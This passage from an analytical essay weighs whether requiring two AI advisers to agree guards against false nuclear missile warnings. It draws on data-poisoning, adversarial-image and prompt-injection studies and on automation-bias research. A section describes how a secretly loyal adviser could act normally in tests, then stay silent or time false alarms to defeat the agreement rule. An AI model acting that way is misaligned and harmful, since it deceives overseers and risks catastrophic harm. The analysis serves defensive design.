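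So a second adviser would probably escape a trait hidden in number lists if it had a different base model from the first, but might not if it had the same one. A buyer can't always tell whether two advisers share a base. The Google and Writer models that made nearly identical mistakes had no publicly known connection. If an attacker had altered a base model directly, each company's later training might not remove the change. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviour survived safety training.

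Ordinary prose can carry a preference between unrelated models much more easily than numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Google model to favour a certain person, country or religion while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject, then trained other models on the rest. After training on answers from a model told to favour Ronald Reagan, Alibaba's Qwen3 named him as a favourite 96% of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 74% and Google's newer Gemma 4 only 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

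This matters for corroboration because two companies could buy the same poisoned dataset from a contractor and train entirely different models on it, and both advisers could pick up the same bias, though not equally strongly. Screening the data did little to prevent this. Even an AI filter given a full description of the attack and its target caught fewer than 6% of the poisoned answers. Having another model reword every answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Asking the trained models direct questions worked better. It raised suspicion every time, though it also did so 30% of the time with a clean model. It worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a cue.

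The poisoned data may be easier to detect than these results suggest. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in it, which people and AI judges could often identify. Draganov and colleagues also poisoned the entire dataset in their main tests. When they diluted it, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than the number, unlike in the 250-document study, so mixing in text from other sources should weaken the effect. A fondness for Reagan is also very different from a false claim that missiles are in flight. The nearest equivalent in a warning centre would be a general tendency to trust or suspect a particular country.

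*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) mainly argues that an attacker can design poisoned training data to spread from one model to others through the text that models generate. Without such design, the paper reports, less than 0.1% of the training data that poisoned models wrote for other models contained the poison. Developers usually ask for text on subjects unrelated to the planted one, so the poisoned behaviour rarely comes up.

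### False evidence that every adviser reads

All of these attacks require an attacker to influence training, usually months before a crisis. An attacker could instead fake the evidence on the day, without any access to the models.

Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, barely noticeable changes to a picture can make an image-recognition model misidentify it. Changes designed for one model sometimes fooled others but often failed, so a second model offered some protection. That protection has largely disappeared. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods against ten commercial models, without using those models to prepare the images. Methods published in 2025 had average success rates between 0.6% and 44%. Two others from 2026 reached about 65%, and the team's own method reached 77.1%.

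An attack counted as successful if the model described the altered picture as something close to the scene the attacker had chosen. The success rate was 77.2% against GPT-5.4, 81.6% against Claude 4.6 and 80.9% against Gemini 3.1. These are separate rates for each model, but they imply a minimum for how many images fooled several models at once. The attack failed on GPT-5.4 for 22.8% of the images and on Claude for 18.4%, so it failed on one or both for at most 41.2%. The other images, at least 58.8%, fooled both models. By the same reasoning, at least 39.7% fooled all three. Requiring GPT-5.4 and Claude to agree would have stopped fewer than half of these attacks.

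The same method can hide a threat as well as invent one. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to detect violence and other unsafe content in pictures. Altering the pictures reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Even if a warning from either model were enough to flag a picture, the two would have caught at most 10.1% of the altered ones.

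Giving the models more time to think did not reliably protect them. GPT-5.5 was fooled 70% of the time with high-effort reasoning and 64% of the time without reasoning. Comparing pictures may not help either. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 insisted that an original portrait and its altered copy showed different people, even with the two side by side. Screenshots of the altered pictures also fooled models.

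However, Nie and colleagues used everyday photographs, which are very different from the infrared readings of a warning satellite. When they halved the permitted size of the changes, average success against six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. An attacker also has to get the altered file in front of the advisers, which is much harder with a closed military feed than with commercial satellite pictures or photographs from social media. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested older models and found that success varied widely between pairs of models, and that images designed against one model could fool a second more easily than the other way round. A government should therefore test a pair in both directions.

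Text is a less reliable way to take control of several models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which people hid instructions in material that AI agents would read, such as web pages. The attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the rates differ so much between makers, a second adviser could help a great deal here. But 0.5% of 12,000 attempts is still about 60 successes, and an attacker could try many versions privately and use only one that works on both models.

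A command with ten minutes to decide would have an obvious reason to choose a model built for speed, but such models may be much more vulnerable. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested four models that make quick decisions without step-by-step reasoning, and planted either a false conclusion or false evidence in what they read. Of the 1,365 tasks that one model had answered correctly before the tampering, it still answered only 13.4% correctly under both kinds of planted text.

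A false report can mislead several advisers without exploiting any weakness in the models. If a fabricated video of the kind Shanahan expects is good enough to deceive experienced analysts, every adviser that sees it and weighs its evidence correctly will conclude that an attack is likely. This is the best argument against relying on agreement between AI advisers, because they may all be honest, competent and built by different companies, and still agree only because the forgery is convincing.

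Giving advisers separate evidence can solve this problem, but adding more advisers won't. If one adviser receives only satellite data and another only radar data, the attacker has to fake both consistently and at the same moment. Each adviser would then have less evidence and would probably make more mistakes alone. Intelligence reports are harder to divide, because one false story can reach several agencies by different routes, as Curveball's did.

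### A compromised adviser's best moment

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that future loyal models will cooperate for a long time, then act once they have enough power to matter. Lamerton and Roger's models already behaved normally in almost every conversation that did not meet their condition.

If the attacker wants a real attack to go unanswered, a compromised adviser can report nothing when the attack comes, since a two-of-two rule blocks action unless both advisers report the attack. The compromised adviser doesn't need to predict what the other will report, and its silence leaves no false alarm for anyone to investigate beforehand.

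An attacker who wants a false alarm needs the honest adviser to make a mistake, so the compromised adviser should save its false claim for a case likely to confuse the honest one. The table uses the earlier example, in which one quiet case in 30 is hard and an honest adviser misreads 30% of the hard cases. It shows how often the second adviser raises a false alarm and how often both advisers raise one in the same case.

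| When the second adviser reports an attack | Its own false alarms | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| By honest mistake, in 30% of hard cases | 1% | 0.3% |
| In every quiet case | 100% | 1% |
| In every hard case | 3.3% | 1% |
| Exactly when the honest adviser does | 1% | 1% |

A compromised adviser would expose itself within a day if it reported an attack in every quiet case. It can produce just as many false agreements by reporting attacks only in hard cases, because the honest adviser errs only in those cases. If it can see or predict the honest adviser's answers, it can make false agreements more than three times as common while its individual record looks exactly like an honest adviser's. Predicting the answers may not be difficult if the honest adviser is a commercial model that the attacker can also buy and study.

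A second alarm that copies the first adds no information. If the chance of an attack in a crisis is 1 in 100 before any alarm, the first alarm raises it to 49% and the copy leaves it there, but a leader who believes the two advisers are independent will put it at 99%.

Testing the pair together would reveal an adviser that always copied the other, since the two would never disagree, but it would miss one that answered honestly throughout testing and copied only once, in a real crisis. Keeping each adviser's answer hidden until both have reported prevents direct copying, but one adviser could still predict the other's answer and match it.

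The attacker can also create the hard case by staging an alarm. If one of the two advisers is already compromised, the attacker only has to fool the honest one. Each staged alarm then has a 30% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%, compared with 61% against two honest advisers.

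## How people use advice from one machine or several

A false report from an AI adviser does harm only if someone believes it. Governments count on officers and leaders to reject such reports, but people judge evidence differently once a machine has given them an answer.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong cue without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no cue. In missile warning, a commission error would mean accepting an adviser's false alarm, and an omission error would mean missing an attack that the adviser failed to report.

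### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a well-known test of both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students steered a simple flight simulator with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the map and gauges were always correct.

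The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

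Yet the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it handled an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. A command that compared only these averages would adopt the aid. To find the new errors, it would have to look separately at the cases in which the aid was wrong.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain the result. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi (2009) warns against blaming such errors on complacency, since they can also come from the way people weigh uncertain evidence. The aid announced 94% of events, so its silence was evidence that nothing was happening, but it was a mistake to stop looking at the gauges, which were always right.

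### Crews, training and accountability

Skitka's group tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the displays and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 events. A checker without arithmetic to do might have performed better, but Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a parallel NASA study of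 two-person pilot crews.

A second officer watching the same AI adviser is a poor substitute for a second, independent source of advice. Both officers get the same cue at the same moment, and it may lead both to stop looking for other evidence.

The crew experiment also tested three remedies. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two errors to them in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. That is consistent with Skitka's result, since the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong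 instructions.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. An officer monitoring an AI adviser's output may also have to run a conference call and answer questions from several command posts.

Accountability seems to reduce both errors. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of them. Military commands already hold officers accountable, but often for speed as well as accuracy. An officer who expects more blame for a slow report than for a wrong one may have little reason to check the advice.

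### A friend-or-foe test in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task and a much larger sample. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was correct, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

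Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Each question had two possible answers and the adviser was right half the time, no better than chance, so it would have disagreed with participants in only about half of those rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they gave way in nearly half of all disagreements.

People deferred slightly more often to a human analyst than to an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, and slightly more often to the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. Similarly, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Replacing one of two AI advisers with a person therefore won't necessarily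 make the leader more critical, though it may add different evidence.

In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least AI background switched 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias in nuclear-armed states may decline as they gain experience with AI.

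The 2023 experiment gives only weak support for that hope. It compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone changes with experience. Its main measure also mixes good and bad decisions, because someone who switches to a correct answer is using the advice well.

The experiment provides little evidence about time pressure, for a similar reason. The hard rounds gave people seven seconds instead of ten, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier rounds. People deferred to the AI about 3.5 percentage points more often in the hard rounds, and any of these differences could explain the increase. Horowitz and Kahn didn't set out to test the effect of time limits because they consider it well established by earlier research.

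### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers have several times tested how doctors, who have much more relevant experience than the public, respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

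When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell much less for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians in a 2025 trial in Pakistan worked through six fictitious cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. About 70% of them chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial's own paper is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

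Half of the physicians received sound suggestions, and half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases. In a newsletter, Patel gives the average scores as 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. Patel calls this a 14-point reduction, although the difference is 11.6 points; the larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment. Because the scores cover all six cases, the drop in the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. The doctors were already free to ignore the AI, so a rule that leaves the final decision to a human would not have prevented these errors.

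Machine advice can be worth using even if it sometimes misleads people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that cited medical sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians made 736 decisions, first alone and then with the system. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

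The 23 reversals depended heavily on how doctors judged the citations. When the system was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of the citations supported the system kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random, so some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because they already doubted themselves.

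An AI adviser selects both its answer and the evidence it cites, but the citations can still feel like a second source. An officer who opens the references and finds that they fit the adviser's assessment has checked that its account is consistent, without checking whether an independent channel supports it.

Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the radar track behind a claim could make checking that easy, but a page of reasoning about an enemy's intentions probably would not.

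The same summary reports that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A warning centre could ask each officer to record a quick judgement from the sensor data first. That would take some of the decision time, but it would preserve a judgement the AI had not influenced.

### When a second adviser disagrees

Most of these experiments gave people one adviser. An exception is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this group saw a score and a red, amber or green light, which reflected the average rating that three language models from different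 families gave the recommendation.

The physicians who saw the ratings scored significantly higher. This is encouraging for corroboration, but the three models had an easy task. Researchers had inserted the errors into one adviser's answers, much as if someone had tampered with it, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. If all the models had made the same mistake, the light could have turned green. The trial also can't show how much the light alone contributed, because the same physicians received the accuracy figure.

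Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied second opinions more generally in *Does More Advice Help?*. When people always saw a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation, they followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more correct ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. This tradeoff is more acceptable when the AI recommends a missile launch than when it recommends a precaution.

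In these experiments, people could decide for themselves what to do when advisers disagreed. A corroboration requirement removes that choice for the action it covers, which protects against a leader who picks whichever adviser confirms an existing suspicion. It offers no such protection when the advisers agree.

### When the advisers agree

People often treat agreeing reports as independent even when they share a source, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from several computers' reports. The reports were independent in one version of the experiment, while in another most of them also mixed in the first computer's figure, and the experimenters explained exactly how.

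Suppose the four computers' own figures are 100, 20, 20 and 20, so the best estimate is their average, 40. The first computer reports its own figure, but each of the others reports the average of its own figure and the first computer's, so people see 100, 60, 60 and 60. Averaging these reports gives 70, which is too high because the first figure is included in all four. Many participants made this kind of mistake, although most had the arithmetic skills to avoid it. Participants did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying independent figures.

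A president with two AI advisers would face a harder version of the problem. Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew precisely how the reports overlapped. Nobody could tell a president how two AI models' advice overlaps, and even if someone could, there would be no time to calculate a correction.

People can also give too much weight to verbal reports that share a source. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read several articles that reached the same conclusion, drawing either on different original sources or on a single one. People were equally confident either way, even immediately after saying that agreement among independent sources was more believable. These readers could see when the articles shared a source, which was harder for the analysts who trusted Curveball's claims.

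People can distinguish independent sources from those that share evidence. Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, found that readers gave more weight to independent sources when the researchers made the independence obvious. This favours a display that puts shared evidence next to the verdict, such as "two advisers report an attack, both from the same satellite". Two green lights side by side would encourage the leader to treat the reports as independent. Better still, before any crisis, staff could use the two advisers' measured errors to calculate the combined probability for each pattern of agreement, so that the leader never has to estimate it.

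### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the false alarms at NORAD, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that added safeguards can do more harm than good. He wrote it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials were rushing to put more guards at nuclear sites. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) sets out the three ways Sagan thought added safeguards could backfire.

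Adding backups can undermine safety in three ways. The first is common-cause failure, which Sagan called common-mode error. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, each added guard might secretly be working for terrorists. The second is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, which can offset the safety they have gained.

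Each AI adviser added to a panel brings another company's staff and software into contact with the command system. Officers may check an alarm less carefully if they know a second model has already checked it. Leaders who trust the panel might also accept shorter decision times or keep more missiles ready to launch.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, replied that Sagan's argument was a warning, not proof that more guards would reduce security. His main objection, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), is that the result depends on how much guards shirk, which nobody had measured. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would lower everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value,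 in which case the force never becomes worthless.

The two models differ much less for the small numbers of guards that matter here. Suppose guards act independently and the force succeeds if any one of them does. Adding a second guard then raises the chance of success from 75% to 84% in Sagan's model and to 87% in Bunn's. A third guard very slightly lowers the chance in Sagan's model, while in Bunn's it continues to rise until the fifth. The second guard would add nothing only if each guard's effectiveness fell from 75% to 50%.

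Bunn also pointed out that having more guards can help against insiders. With enough guards, a site can require two people for any critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. This is close to the argument for requiring two AI advisers to agree.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy has little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis reasoned that a single guard, unlike a spare engine, may not be able to do the whole job. This objection is weaker for AI advisers, because each can assess an attack alone. Ghaffarzadegan also cites Yellman, who thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy, and Carroll, who thought its most important effect was to make people feel safe.

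Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation of a site that keeps hiring guards. Infiltration made security fall after an initial rise, because the site hired people faster than it could vet them. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation did not cause such a fall by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration. The simulation assumed Sagan's mechanisms, so it shows what they could do together, not how strong they are in reality. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, proves that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

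Shirking can cancel much of the benefit of a second AI adviser. Suppose one adviser raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet cases, and an officer who knows it is the only adviser rejects 60% of these alarms. False alarms then get past the officer in 0.40% of quiet cases. Two advisers with an error correlation of 0.3 both raise a false alarm in 0.31% of quiet cases. If their agreement leads the officer to reject only 10% of these alarms, false alarms get through in 0.28% of quiet cases. The second adviser then reduces the false alarms that get through by less than a third, compared with more than two-thirds if the officer had still rejected 60%.

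The benefit disappears if the officer would have caught 69% of a lone adviser's false alarms but accepts everything two advisers agree on. No experiment has measured these rates in a warning centre. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong answers far less often when a citation seemed to support those answers, so a large drop in scrutiny when two advisers agree is at least plausible.

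### From students and doctors to command staff

Students working for course credit differ from missile-warning officers in training, motivation and selection, so the laboratory percentages probably don't apply to command staff. But automation bias also appears in pilots and doctors, and the Patriot crew who followed a wrong classification in 2003 were trained soldiers in a war, so command staff probably have the same tendency.

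Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more reluctant to trust algorithms as the stakes rise. This reluctance helps if a warning is false but does harm if it is real, so it doesn't make up for an unreliable adviser.

Missile-warning officers also have a different experience of alarms from the students in the flight simulator, whose aid was usually correct when it announced something. Every report of a nuclear attack has so far been false, which may help explain why officers doubted the alarms of 1980 and 1983. They might resist a false alarm from an AI adviser better than the students resisted their aid. But if the adviser correctly dismissed several harmless events every day, officers would learn to accept "no threat" without looking. In quiet times, omission errors could therefore be the more serious problem.

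Leaders are even harder to study. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults can stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, since the task requires no political experience. That argument doesn't extend to a president, who has little practice with warning data and hears a summary from people who may already have deferred to the machine. A president who knows a little about AI could also be in the group that deferred to it most often.

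Exercises could provide better evidence. Bunn recommended using mock attacks on nuclear sites, designed by people outside the guard force, to measure how guards perform in forces of different sizes. A command could run similar exercises with real warning crews, giving some crews one AI adviser and others two. In some runs one adviser would be wrong, and in others both would make the same mistake. The crews would know that no real missiles were coming, so they might be more alert than usual or less afraid of being wrong. Even so, the exercises would show whether officers check less when two advisers agree.

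## What safety regulators require and nuclear analysts propose

Nuclear power plants and airliners already depend on computers that back each other up but could all fail for the same reason. Their regulators and engineers have had to decide what counts as a separate channel and what evidence is enough to show that a channel is separate.

### What a reactor owner has to show

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and neutron levels, and shuts the reactor down if they leave a safe range. The system has several copies so that one broken part can't disable it, but if every copy runs the same software, one bug could disable them all. Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required anyone who installs a digital protection system to show that the plant could cope with such a common-cause failure.

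Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains how to check whether a plant would stay safe if identical parts of its protection system failed together. An engineer divides the system into blocks, such as computers or networks, chosen so that a fault inside one shouldn't spread to the others. The engineer then assumes that all identical blocks fail at once and send the most harmful plausible signals, and works out the result for each accident the plant should survive. If too much radiation would escape, the plant needs a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

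The original method needs no estimate of how likely the failure is. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the current guide for NRC reviewers, accepts that traditional design analysis can't predict that likelihood. A government could treat AI advisers the same way, without knowing how correlated their errors are. It would assume that both advisers falsely report an attack at the same moment, then ask what would still prevent a launch. If the only remaining safeguard is a president with a few minutes to decide, the design needs another one.

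Preckshot distinguished six kinds of diversity. The right-hand column of the table suggests an equivalent for missile warning.

| Kind | Example in a reactor | Possible equivalent in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital circuits | A rule-based program and an AI model |
| Equipment | Computers with different processors | Advisers running on different hardware |
| Functional | Control rods and boron injection | One adviser looks for an attack, the other for innocent explanations |
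| Human | Different companies, managers and testers | Different AI developers |
| Signal | Neutron levels and pressure | Infrared and radar data |
| Software | Different algorithms | Different base models and training data |

Preckshot warned that buying from two manufacturers doesn't guarantee diversity, because both may use the same chips or even relabel the same circuit board. He would accept two digital systems as diverse if they had different equipment from different makers and also differed either in their software or in both their functions and their signals. By that standard, the case for treating two language models from different companies as diverse is weak if they are given the same reports, particularly if they were trained on much of the same text.

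The NRC guide is stricter about what two diverse parts of one system may share. Each part must be able to do the safety job alone. They can't share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could stop the system from doing its job, or engineering or maintenance tools that could damage both. An owner can avoid the need for diversity by testing the system with every possible combination and sequence of inputs, but no language model could pass such a test.

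Diversity is shown by a documented engineering argument rather than a measured rate of joint failure. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) addressed the question "how much diversity is enough?" and proposed three acceptable strategies. The most diverse pairs analogue with digital equipment, the next pairs two distinct digital technologies, and the least diverse pairs different versions of one technology, such as two makes of microprocessor. Two language models would fall into the last group. The same NRC-sponsored research also produced a method for scoring diversity, but according to the 2024 guide, nobody has benchmarked it and reviewers shouldn't rely on it alone.

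In 2022 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners for the flexibility to use risk estimates, which in some cases could mean having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with edits. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (I&C stands for instrumentation and control), an owner can now show that a common-cause failure would add little risk, or that measures other than diversity would prevent it or limit the harm. Diversity remains compulsory if the failure is a significant risk and the owner can't show that the other measures are adequate. The control room must also have independent displays and manual controls, unless the owner offers something equally safe.

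The older rule is the better model for AI advisers. Reactor owners can estimate risk from detailed accident analyses, but nobody has comparable evidence on how AI advisers fail during missile warning.

### Dissimilar computers in aircraft

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes two requirements for Airbus flight controls. The computers must not send wrong signals, and they must remain available, so aircraft engineers can't rely on switching everything off.

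Airbus meets both by pairing its computers. One computer monitors another, and the pair shuts down if their outputs differ by more than a set amount, according to Bishop. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. Different companies design and supply the primary and secondary computers, which also have different processors, as Sommerville (2004) notes. Airbus uses these differences in addition to developing its software to the most demanding level of the aviation standard, according to Traverse (2003).

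Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing units called lanes. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that each computer compares its command with those of the other two and outputs the middle value, so a single wildly wrong command has no effect. Bartley, who worked at Boeing, calls the nine lanes identical, while Y. C. Yeh, another Boeing engineer, described the three lanes in each computer as dissimilar. Both could be right if Bartley meant only that the lanes do the same job.

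The 777 also has rules for disagreement and failure. If one of its three radio altimeters has failed and the other two disagree too much, the computers discard both readings. If the flight computers become unusable, mainly analogue units can control the aircraft without them. An airline may fly the aircraft for only one day with a whole primary computer out of service. As evidence of diversity, these accounts again describe design choices, such as suppliers and processors, but give no measured error correlation.

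### Why shutting down a reactor is an easier decision

Canada requires two independent and diverse shutdown systems in its reactors, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In the CANDU reactor, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Either can stop the reactor on its own, even if the other fails to detect a danger. An unnecessary shutdown costs money, but it usually leaves the plant in a safe state.

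Unlike a reactor shutdown, a missile launch must require both advisers to agree, because letting either one trigger a launch would nearly double the false alarms. Not launching is also a riskier default than shutting down a reactor, since it could do great harm if the attack is real.

Borderline cases are also easier to handle in a reactor. Bishop points out that either shutting down or continuing is acceptable when conditions are close to the limit, so a small disagreement only delays the shutdown until the readings become clearer. A president may not have time to wait for clearer evidence. Reactor and aircraft rules are therefore good precedents for keeping channels separate, but not for deciding how many of them must agree.

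### Four ways to handle urgent AI advice

The case for requiring separate confirmation is that a second channel can block a false alarm, whatever its cause, if it doesn't share the same fault. Hays's proposal for three independent AI systems comes closest to such a requirement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable whose participants also wanted redundant systems wherever AI could increase nuclear risk.

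People who prefer to merge all the evidence into one verdict can reply that a two-channel rule wastes information. Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce a score that averages 0 when there is no attack and 3.97 when there is one, and the scores vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. If each sensor raises an alarm above 2.33, each has the running example's 1% false-alarm rate and misses 5% of attacks. As before, requiring both alarms cuts false alarms to 0.01% but misses 9.75% of attacks. A program that adds the two scores and raises an alarm above 5.26 also has a 0.01% false-alarm rate but misses only 2.9% of attacks, because a strong reading from one sensor can make up for a weak one from the other. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of statistics, shows that no other rule based on these scores can miss fewer attacks at that false-alarm rate.

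Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who previously worked for the US Joint Staff, argues in an essay for the same roundtable that AI could combine sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence about an enemy's readiness. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system, but gives no figures. Another memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, adds that faster processing could give leaders more time.

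The theorem applies only if the program correctly models how its sensors behave, and sensor fusion in early warning has the same weakness. If an unforeseen fault leaves the satellite's score stuck at 6, the merged system raises a false alarm in 77% of quiet cases, compared with 1% under the two-channel rule.

A third approach makes early advice less important by giving the president longer to decide. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, calls this "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. He thinks presidents would probably be uncertain during an alarm, and he wants them to have an alternative to launching at once or doing nothing. The president could order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any land-based missiles that survive. The president would cancel the order if the alarm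 proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president.

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to AI. They imagine an operator who has less than two minutes to assess an alarm and whose new machine-learning system no longer shows the raw data. A delayed order would leave time for more sensor evidence or confirmation that weapons had landed. They also cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike, which weakens the case for launching them early.

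Bombers already provide this option, because a president can recall them, but Winnefeld answers that they are a small part of the force and rarely on alert. A more serious problem is that the delayed response goes ahead unless someone cancels it. He considers it extremely unlikely that a false warning, a launch order and the loss of the president or the command system would all happen together. But an attacker could cause this combination by faking the warning and then cutting communications. Falcone and colleagues recognise this danger and reply that other ways of communicating would still work, because there would have been no real attack to destroy them. It would be safer to require evidence of nuclear explosions before the delayed order could take effect, as the Soviet Union did for its reserve command post.

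The first argument for keeping AI out of warning and advice altogether is that it might add little. A radar can't detect a missile below the horizon, however fast the software is. Attacks are so rare that developers would have to train a model largely on simulations, which Falcone and colleagues say could be wrong if the underlying intelligence is wrong. Exhaustive testing is impossible, and people often follow bad advice from a machine. A ban avoids all these problems and doesn't depend on anyone measuring error correlation correctly. It also preserves delay, which one participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable valued because it leaves time for diplomacy.

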